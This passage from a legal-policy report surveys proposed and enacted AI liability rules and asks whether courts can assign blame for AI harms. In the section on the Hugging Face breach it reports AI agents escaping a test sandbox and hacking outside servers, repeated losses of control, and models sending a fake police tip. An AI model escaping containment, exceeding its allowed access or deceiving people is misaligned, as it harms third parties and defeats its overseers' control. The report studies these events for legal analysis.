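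Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from it. For an ordinary injury, this gives the victim a second company to sue. After a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, the rule could also bankrupt a deployer that did nothing wrong, since its right to recover the money from the developer would be worth little.

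Claimants would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The liability provisions set no cap and require no insurance. States could keep stronger protections, so the bill would set a national minimum.

It also has a gap for models that escape before release. The strict liability claim and the test for a defective design both concern a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model. A court might allow such a case under the negligence claims, but the text is better suited to defects in released products than to failures during testing.

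Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released as a discussion draft in March 2026, copies much of this scheme. Barnes & Thornburg's alert *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes the same claims against developers, exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and treatment of deployers. The draft adds a duty of care for chatbots, and a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law. It would also override state AI frameworks, whereas the AI LEAD Act would leave stronger state protections in place.

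#### Liability for what AI agents do

A newer proposal addresses AI agents that act in ways their developers did not intend. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for people who have no contract with the developer to sue over harm that an agent causes (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

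Such a rule would solve a problem that Weil described to Bloomberg. An agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US computer hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts on its own.

Kahn raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. It could restrict open-source AI because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot supervise or withdraw the copies, so it could not control its liability. It might push companies into their customers' markets because a developer that has to pay for accidents in its customers' businesses anyway may prefer to run those businesses itself and keep the revenue. The CLAIM Act would affect developers of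 agents most, because agents can reach people who never chose to use them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a narrower bill by October 1, 2026. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. This is a fault standard, so a claimant would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the bill's supporters argued liability would give companies more reason to stop attacks by rogue agents.

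The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the attack on Hugging Face better than the AI LEAD Act because it targets hacking rather than a product for sale. But it would not help the victims of an agent that caused a disaster without hacking anything.

#### State law and model bills

Of the American measures discussed here, only California's AB 316 has become law. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a new claim. The claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Developers that can no longer blame the system's autonomy may therefore argue that its behavior was unforeseeable.

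The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) comes closest to addressing the largest harms directly. Frontier developers would be liable for catastrophic harm from their models without proof of carelessness or a defect, even if they had followed industry practice. The bill also contains a legislative finding that frontier AI has the features of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil has to rely on judges to accept this classification, but a legislature could adopt it in one vote.

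Courts consider whether an activity is common, while the institute's model bill refers to whether the activity is concentrated among a few companies that profit from it. Frontier AI development easily meets that condition.

The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) is less ambitious. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable. The bill would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to smaller businesses. An AI company can usually dictate terms to a small firm that builds on its model, and if those terms make the firm responsible for everything, the company has less reason to make the model safer.

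### Statutes that limit liability

Legislatures can also use their power to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity when their AI system makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and keep it up to date. The bill would not cover self-driving vehicles or protect developers that acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct, as NBC News reported.

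Lummis argues that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. They already owe their clients a duty of care and usually carry insurance, so the client has someone to sue. The disclosure requirement would also help professionals choose tools that suit the job. The argument is reasonable when the professional can check the system's answer, as an engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, but much less so when the system is useful because it does things the professional cannot check.

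Pearson (2026) argues that AI models are so complex and unpredictable that the law should instead protect their end users from negligence claims. The two proposals differ on who is better placed to prevent harm. A user controls the task and can refuse to rely on a doubtful answer, but only the developer can change how the model behaves. A legislature that adopted both protections without making someone else pay would leave some injured people with no one to sue.

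Under Ball's private governance proposal, developers that met a private certifier's standards would receive a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A certifier could decertify a developer that stopped following its standards, and a government commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that neglected its job. The developers it had certified would then have to find a new certifier or lose their protection.

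Ball wants specialists to set standards beforehand, and to be able to revise them quickly, instead of having juries set them after an accident. Misuse is a good place to start, because the law does not normally hold a kitchen knife's maker liable for a stabbing. A company facing unpredictable lawsuits over its customers' conduct might also refuse many legitimate requests, which is one of Ramakrishnan's worries about strict liability.

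But misuse is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The safe harbour would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in these cases, and a criminal who misuses a model is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the victims. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have gone further, since it applied specifically to the largest harms.

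Legislatures could offer weaker protection by letting a certificate count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, while leaving the claimant free to prove otherwise. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could similarly consider compliance with safety law but still find the product defective. Legislatures could also require independent checks instead of encouraging them with a promise of immunity. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte have drafted a Great American AI Act that would require large frontier developers to submit to outside audits or face civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

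ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a study of liability for autonomous AI, recommends more research on combining different approaches. For example, a legislature could protect certified developers from small claims over misuse but keep them liable for catastrophic harm, where victims most need compensation.

The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who is liable | What the claimant must show | Harms covered |
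|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, including an AI developer, and sometimes importers and sellers | A defect that caused the harm, with help from presumptions | Death, injury, and damage to private property and data |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Developer, and sometimes the deployer | Carelessness, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm |
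| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft | Much as in the AI LEAD Act | Much as in the AI LEAD Act | Much as in the AI LEAD Act |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developer | That the agent caused the harm, but not carelessness | Harm to third parties from AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill | Developers and operators of agents | For developers, a failure to set reasonable limits | Hacking |
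| California AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law | The same as under existing law | Those that existing law covers |
| RISE Act | Senate bill | The professional, and the developer only in exceptional cases | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or missing disclosures, to sue the developer | Errors in professional services |
| Ball's safe harbour | Proposal | The person who misused the model | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, to sue a certified developer | Harm from misuse |

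### One blackout under three sets of rules

The hypothetical AI agent from the first section has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of disabling a regional power grid and causing $200 billion in losses. A precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. To compare the statutes, suppose the losses consist of:

- $10 billion for deaths and injuries
- $20 billion for damage to homes and private belongings
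- $30 billion for damage to power equipment and other business property
- $140 billion in lost revenue for businesses whose own property is undamaged

Under the EU directive, only the first two items count, so claimants could recover at most $30 billion. The developer's expected damages are $30 million a year, and the precaution would cut them by $15 million. Even if the precaution made the agent safe enough for the developer to escape liability, it would save the developer only $30 million. A developer that considered only this liability would therefore skip the precaution, although it would make society $40 million a year better off, net of its cost.

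Businesses could still sue under national fault rules, and their claims might change the developer's decision. They would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness led to the agent's behaviour. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made the second point easier to prove.

Under the CLAIM Act, the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness, and nearly everyone who depends on the grid would be a third party. The developer's decision would then depend on which losses claimants can recover. If they can recover all $200 billion, the precaution would save the developer $100 million a year, enough to make it worth taking. The developer's total cost would still be $160 million a year, more than the $120 million the agent earns, so it would probably withdraw the agent. If courts followed the usual rule and excluded lost revenue, claimants could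 recover $60 billion. The precaution would then save only $30 million a year, so the developer would skip it and keep the agent on the market.

Ball's safe harbour would protect a developer only if someone misused the agent. If a customer instructed the agent to attack the grid, a certified developer that had not been grossly negligent would owe nothing. If the agent acted on its own, ordinary negligence law would apply.

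| Rule | Loss that claimants can recover | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Does liability justify the $60 million cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | $30 billion | $15 million | No |
| CLAIM Act, all losses | $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| CLAIM Act, without lost revenue | $60 billion | $30 million | No |
| Safe harbour, after misuse | $0 | $0 | No |

A certifier could still require the precaution. The developer would then spend $60 million a year and make $60 million from the agent, and the public would bear the remaining $100 million a year of expected losses. But the developer chooses its certifier, and if a rival body accepted a precaution costing $10 million, the developer would save $50 million a year by switching. The public's protection would then depend on the government commission noticing the weak standard and acting before the blackout, since revoking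 a licence afterwards would not restore power or pay for the losses.

The figures in the table assume that the developer can pay. If it can't pay in full, an injured person could collect less under the broad version of the CLAIM Act than under the narrower EU directive. A developer with only $50 billion could pay the whole $30 billion due under the directive, provided businesses did not also win large claims under national law. Under the broad version of the CLAIM Act, the same $50 billion would have to cover $200 billion of claims. Unless the statute gave priority to injured people, they would share the money with businesses claiming lost revenue and receive about 25 cents for each dollar of harm.

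## Whether courts can trace an AI disaster to a responsible party

Every liability rule requires a defendant whom a court can connect to the harm. Abraham and Sharkey think existing doctrines can often make that connection, but Weil and the drafters of the new statutes are less confident. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early test. In the largest, OpenAI admits that its agents caused the damage, but it is still unclear who can hold the company liable.

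### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

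Other targets included databases of widely used software code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other developers had similar problems. For example, Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during a test, Stanciuc reports.

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, since it lost confidential data and had to deal with the breach, but by early October it had not sued. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST's founder told WIRED that Hugging Face had not sued for "structural reasons" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Eight other states cited the breach in consumer protection suits on October 14. Iowa's suit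 includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on November 16.

### Duty to strangers

Someone injured in a blackout caused by an AI agent would have little trouble showing that the developer owed them a duty of care. Hugging Face would have more trouble, because its losses seem to be mainly financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for income they lost after a well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months and thousands of residents moved out. California's Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely financial loss. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that taking or altering data damages property, or that its case deserves an exception.

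*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the best-known ruling on what a chatbot company owes its users. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk or take sufficient precautions. Conway also treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

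The ruling settled neither the facts nor Florida law, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and a federal trial court's reading of Florida law does not bind Florida's own courts. The distinction between an app and the expression it produces could also exclude some of the worst harms. For example, a defendant could argue that a chatbot's instructions for an attack are expression rather than a defect in the app, such as a missing age check.

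Garcia never had to prove her allegations. ABC17 News reported that Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed *Garcia* but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

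### Foreseeability and the missing precaution

California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without the safeguards it puts on public releases, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. LASST says the agents first accessed the internet on May 26, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, three days before the attack began. If those dates are right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an escape.

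OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. A court can find a company negligent even if the rest of its industry was just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

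The Hugging Face claimants can at least name precautions, such as closer monitoring or a longer halt after the first escape. A developer that had used every known safeguard would be much harder to sue, as *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Walters argued that a careful company would not have released a system that invents accusations. The judge replied that this would impose strict liability rather than negligence, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake however careful it was.

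The decision supports Weil's claim that courts avoid judging whether a company should have released a model at all. But it comes from one trial court, in a case where the journalist soon realised the accusation was false. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a similar defamation claim against Google over its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck still has to prove the claim, so the two rulings do not conflict.

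### Proving that the model made the difference

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. The company says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

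That defence has yet to reach a jury. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the National Law Review reported. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings *Raine* under the same judge as the others and pauses challenges to the claims, but it does not decide who is responsible.

The evidence in these cases is unusually good, because the developer has a transcript and courts can get it quickly. In April 2026 a woman who feared that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her sued OpenAI. Within days a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She knew which company to sue, but a city whose water supply fails after a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, and the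 attack may have destroyed the records of what happened. Even a state with investigators can find it hard to see what happened. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

Statistics can also defeat a claim when the records are complete. Courts normally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 criminals use a model to help them attack power stations and 50 succeed, but 30 would have succeeded without it. The model caused 20 of the 50 disasters, but nobody can tell which 20. In any one case, the chance that the model made the difference is

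20 / 50 = 40%

Every claim fails, so the developer pays nothing for a model that increased the number of disasters by two thirds. Courts have reasoned this way about drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

### When a criminal comes in between

A claimant may prove that a model helped a criminal and still lose because the criminal chose to act. OpenAI makes this kind of argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented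 the attack.

People generally have no duty to stop someone else's crime, but a special relationship can create one. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. A chatbot company may see similar threats, but it has many millions of users and no professional training in judging which threats are serious.

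Two terrorism cases suggest opposite answers about whether companies would be liable for a larger disaster. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, victims sued a manufacturer of the ammonium nitrate allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) because the bombers' deliberate crime had broken the chain of causation. But in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge allowed people hurt on the ground to sue airlines, airport security companies and Boeing. The judge held that a deadly crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers take over a plane, even though nobody had flown hijacked airliners into skyscrapers before.

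The airlines screened passengers to keep hijackers off their planes, while the fertiliser maker had no comparable role. AI developers have moved closer to the airlines' position. They publish assessments of whether their models could help build weapons, and they train the models to refuse such help. A developer that carelessly let those safeguards fail would struggle to argue that the resulting attack was unforeseeable. One that never assessed the risk might find that easier to argue, which gives developers a reason not to assess it.

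The estate of Suzanne Adams, who did not use ChatGPT, has a claim that could test these rules. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in 2025 after long conversations with the chatbot. Her estate and his both allege that it encouraged his delusions. Her estate's suit is among the coordinated cases in San Francisco. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let a parallel suit by Soelberg's estate continue in April 2026, but the decision concerned only whether two courts could hear overlapping cases.

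### Why hacking law fits badly

This ought to be the easier case because no human criminal was part of the chain of events linking OpenAI to Hugging Face. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also lets victims recover the cost of investigating and repairing a breach.

The Act's main provisions apply to someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation. But OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and public accounts of the breach do not suggest that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", according to a report by the research group METR that LASST cites. Even if a court treated that as intent, the intent would be the agent's, not the company's, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person who can break it. The Act also bars suits under it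 for negligent software design.

These rules explain Weil's warning that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable. Hacking law covers the victim's financial loss but requires intent, and a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent, may not cover that loss. The gap is narrower for physical disasters, because a negligence claim would have been available if the same agents had shut down a hospital's machines and injured its patients.

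California's computer crime law requires knowledge, a problem LASST is trying to get around by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy helps LASST by removing a defence, but LASST still has to prove what people at OpenAI knew.

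LASST also has to prove that it lost something itself. Under the computer crime law, the right to sue for damages belongs to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and is not asking for damages. It claims to have lost the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the organisation had not spent the time on the lawsuit. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

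California's attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. The state's main theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the community. This theory fits a developer whose tests threaten any computer on the internet, and it does not depend on one victim's financial losses. But the state is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct, so a win would establish responsibility without necessarily compensating Hugging Face.

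### Dividing blame between developer, deployer and user

OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and set their tasks, so it has no other company to blame for their conduct. Responsibility is harder to trace in ordinary commercial use. A power company might buy an agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model, and an employee might then give the agent a careless instruction that leads to an accident. Each of them could have prevented it and can blame the others. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

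In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had made a component of the Character.AI app. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided infrastructure essential to running it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. A developer that helps a customer build its product could face the same argument. A developer that only sells access to a standard model has a better defence, because suppliers of sound components are usually not liable for what other companies make with them.

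A jury has divided blame between a driver and the maker of a partly automated system. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot driver assistance drove through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

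*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a third party can win at trial against the maker of an automated system even when the user was careless. But responsibility was easier to trace than it would likely be in an AI disaster, because the case involved one car, one driver and a crash the jury could reconstruct, and Tesla had sold the car with the system in it.

Juries can hold a careless party responsible for harm that someone else caused deliberately. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing of its garage and the terrorists 32% responsible. The jury blamed the agency for ignoring warnings about the garage. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but it did so because the Port Authority had immunity as a public body, which an AI company would not have.

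#### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights can break the chain between a disaster and a responsible party in several places. For example, one company might publish the weights, a hobbyist strip out the safeguards, a third person package the result as a hacking tool, and a criminal run it on a rented computer. Even if the victims find out which model the criminal used, the publisher can reply that someone else altered it. Product liability also may not apply, because the publisher gave the weights away.

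A negligence claim remains possible. If people routinely strip the safeguards from open models, a developer can foresee that they will do it to the next one, and the relevant precaution would be to test the model without them before publishing it. Causation would still be difficult to prove, because the criminal could perhaps have used another open model, and a court might then find that this developer's carelessness made no difference.

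Lior's market share proposal would help victims who cannot identify the model that harmed them, but courts may not accept that AI models are interchangeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market share liability to handguns, partly because manufacturers' marketing created different levels of risk. The pills in the DES cases were chemically the same, but two AI models with equal market shares can differ greatly in how readily they help with an attack. Dividing liability by market share would therefore penalise the developer with better safeguards.

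### Three proposed repairs

Courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. The rule worked because both hunters had been careless and both were in court. Both conditions may fail for a claimant who suspects that one of a dozen AI models caused the harm.

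The new burden makes most sense when the developer has the evidence. A company that keeps logs can show what its agent did, and one that failed to keep them has little reason to complain. The burden does less good when nobody has the evidence. In the power station example, the developer could not disprove causation in any of the 50 cases, so it would pay for all of them after causing only 20. Making it pay 40% of the damages in each case would give the right total. Some courts do something similar in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court let a widow sue over a late diagnosis that cut her husband's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, although he would probably have died anyway.

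If one defendant cannot pay, joint liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any other responsible party. The EU directive adopts this rule. Florida has mostly abolished it, so Tesla owed only its third of the $129 million in compensation. Under full joint liability, it could have owed all of it. California keeps joint liability for financial losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering.

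This rule matters a great deal for AI misuse because the person most to blame will often be a criminal with no money. If a jury found a developer 10% responsible for a $20 billion attack, the developer would owe $2 billion under separate liability and up to $20 billion under joint liability. Joint liability protects victims, but it could make a small software firm pay for a large developer's mistake. It also helps only if the claimant can connect at least one solvent defendant to the harm.

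The most novel fix would give AI systems legal duties of their own. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a wrong, and software that owes no duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as people. If the law also made principals liable for their AI agents' breaches, a court could hold OpenAI responsible for an agent's unauthorised entry without finding that any employee intended it.

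This would close the gap in hacking law quite directly, but it would also bring new disputes. A court would have to decide what an agent intended, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. The court would also have to decide who the principal is, which is easy when a developer tests its own agents and hard when a customer runs a modified copy. If the weights were stolen or published, the principal might be a criminal whom nobody can find. Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen the developer's own duty of care avoids the question of the agent's intent, but the victim would have to prove that the developer was careless.

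### The cases that would settle it

The best evidence on whether courts can trace an AI disaster to a responsible party would come from a third party's claim over serious harm from a general-purpose model, if the claim went to trial and the judgment was upheld on appeal. *Walters* ended before trial, *Benavides* concerned a car, and settlements in *Garcia* and its companion cases ended the chatbot claims that had progressed furthest. The Adams case could help by showing whether a developer is liable to a third party for a user's actions, but it would provide little evidence about liability for an agent that acts on its own.

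A suit by Hugging Face would test that more directly than LASST's suit, which could fail just because LASST was not the victim. If Hugging Face proved carelessness but lost because its damage was financial, the case for Ramakrishnan's wider duty or a new statute would be much stronger. If a claimant lost because the developer had taken every precaution anyone could name, that would support Weil's argument for strict liability. If victims of an attack with an open model could not establish which model the attacker had used, even strict liability would not help them, because they would have nobody to sue.

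## Whether case law can learn before the first disaster

Even if a court can trace a disaster to a developer, its ruling comes after the disaster. Supporters of the common law expect disputes over smaller harms to improve the rules before then. American law on car design improved this way. In 1966 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a carmaker had no duty to design cars that protect people in a collision. Another appeals court held the opposite in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), and in 1977 the Chicago court overruled itself. Road accidents killed roughly 50,000 Americans a year over those eleven years.

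Five conditions made this possible:

- similar disputes kept coming to court
- the courts, the carmakers and enough of the injured people or their families survived each accident
- some cases ended in a judgment that later courts could follow
- the facts became public
- carmakers could change their designs before the next accident of the same kind

A single catastrophic incident meets few of the conditions case law needs to develop. If an AI agent causes a $200 billion blackout, there may be no similar dispute for years. The courts will survive, but the developer may go bankrupt, and bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits while the remaining money is shared out. If the developer survives, it will have strong reasons to settle. The government may keep some of the facts secret because they would help other attackers. Case law might still help after a blackout, since other developers could change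 their conduct before a second one, but it could not help after an event that left no working courts.

The hope therefore rests on smaller incidents, and on courts dealing with them quickly enough.

### What repeated disputes can correct

Rubin and Priest argued that bad rules attract more lawsuits, but judges' own preferences also shape the law. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled this in *The Evolution of Common Law*. In their model, appellate judges can move the law toward their preferences by distinguishing a precedent, which means holding that it does not govern a new case because of some fact the earlier court did not consider. Doing so takes effort, and each judge biases the law a little. But each distinction also adds a relevant fact to the rule, and judges with opposite biases partly cancel each other out. On average the law improves, though it rarely becomes fully efficient.

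Suppose that out of every 100 tests of AI agents, 50 involve agents that cannot hack, 20 involve agents that can hack but have no network connection, and 30 involve agents that can hack and have a connection. Only the last 30 need constant monitoring. The first court to hear a case requires monitoring for every agent that can hack, so its rule is wrong about 20 tests. In a later case, a judge who favours developers exempts those 20, along with 10 of the 30 tests that need monitoring. In those 10, the agent can reach only the company's internal network, although it could escape from there. The rule is now wrong about 10 tests, and a third judge can correct it.

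Courts can correct a rule only when a suitable dispute reaches an appellate court, and the correction works only if the facts haven't changed in the meantime. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, so an exemption for isolated tests that suits one generation of models might not suit the next.

Courts can also discard an old rule and start again. In a companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer found that this makes rules unstable and seldom efficient, regardless of which disputes are litigated. AI liability law is likely to have the same problem if the technology keeps making old distinctions useless.

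The best empirical test concerns the rule that may stop Hugging Face from recovering its financial losses. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, read 461 state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 that applied this rule to construction disputes. The law moved towards agreement for about 25 years but never settled. In the last decade of the study, courts increasingly created exceptions that most other states rejected, and they issued contradictory rulings in cases that looked nearly identical.

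Construction is in some ways a hard test. Builders and owners can usually decide by contract who bears a loss, so judges disagree about whether tort law should interfere. Niblett and colleagues expected courts to converge faster on less controversial rules. But the 461 decisions amount to only about 13 a year nationwide, and construction changes far more slowly than AI.

### From the first warning to the first ruling

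Asbestos shows how long the whole process can take. In 1924 a doctor in England described the lung disease asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. The first official American compensation claim followed in 1927, and doctors universally accepted the hazard by the mid-1930s. These dates come from Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). The case concerned Clarence Borel, a Texan who began installing asbestos insulation in 1936. At the end of the day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". No manufacturer warned him during his 33 years in the trade.

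Borel learned in January 1969 that he had asbestosis. He sued eleven manufacturers that October and died before the trial. On September 10, 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for his widow, with total damages of $79,436.24. By then the danger of asbestos had been public knowledge for more than 30 years, as ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) notes.

Courts caused only part of the delay. Asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear, and this misled researchers too. Researchers who surveyed insulation workers in naval shipyards in 1945 found only three cases and called the work relatively safe, but 95% of the workers had spent less than ten years in the trade. Twenty years later, a study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of the disease in almost half of them.

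The ruling enabled many more people to sue. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005). The Los Angeles Times reported that the suits had driven 66 companies into bankruptcy protection (*Asbestos Injury Payouts Reach $70 Billion*). Because the disease develops slowly, many of these claimants had breathed the dust before any appellate court ruled that manufacturers had to warn them.

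An AI agent that breaks into a computer does its damage at once, so a lawsuit can start soon afterward. *Garcia* moved quickly by legal standards. The teenager died in February 2024, his mother sued in October, the court ruled on dismissal in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

AI moved faster. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a period of *m* months, they therefore grow by a factor of

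2^(m / 3.6)

The table applies that pace to the two cases.

| Stage | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, from death to the ruling on dismissal | 15 months | 4.2 | 18 times |
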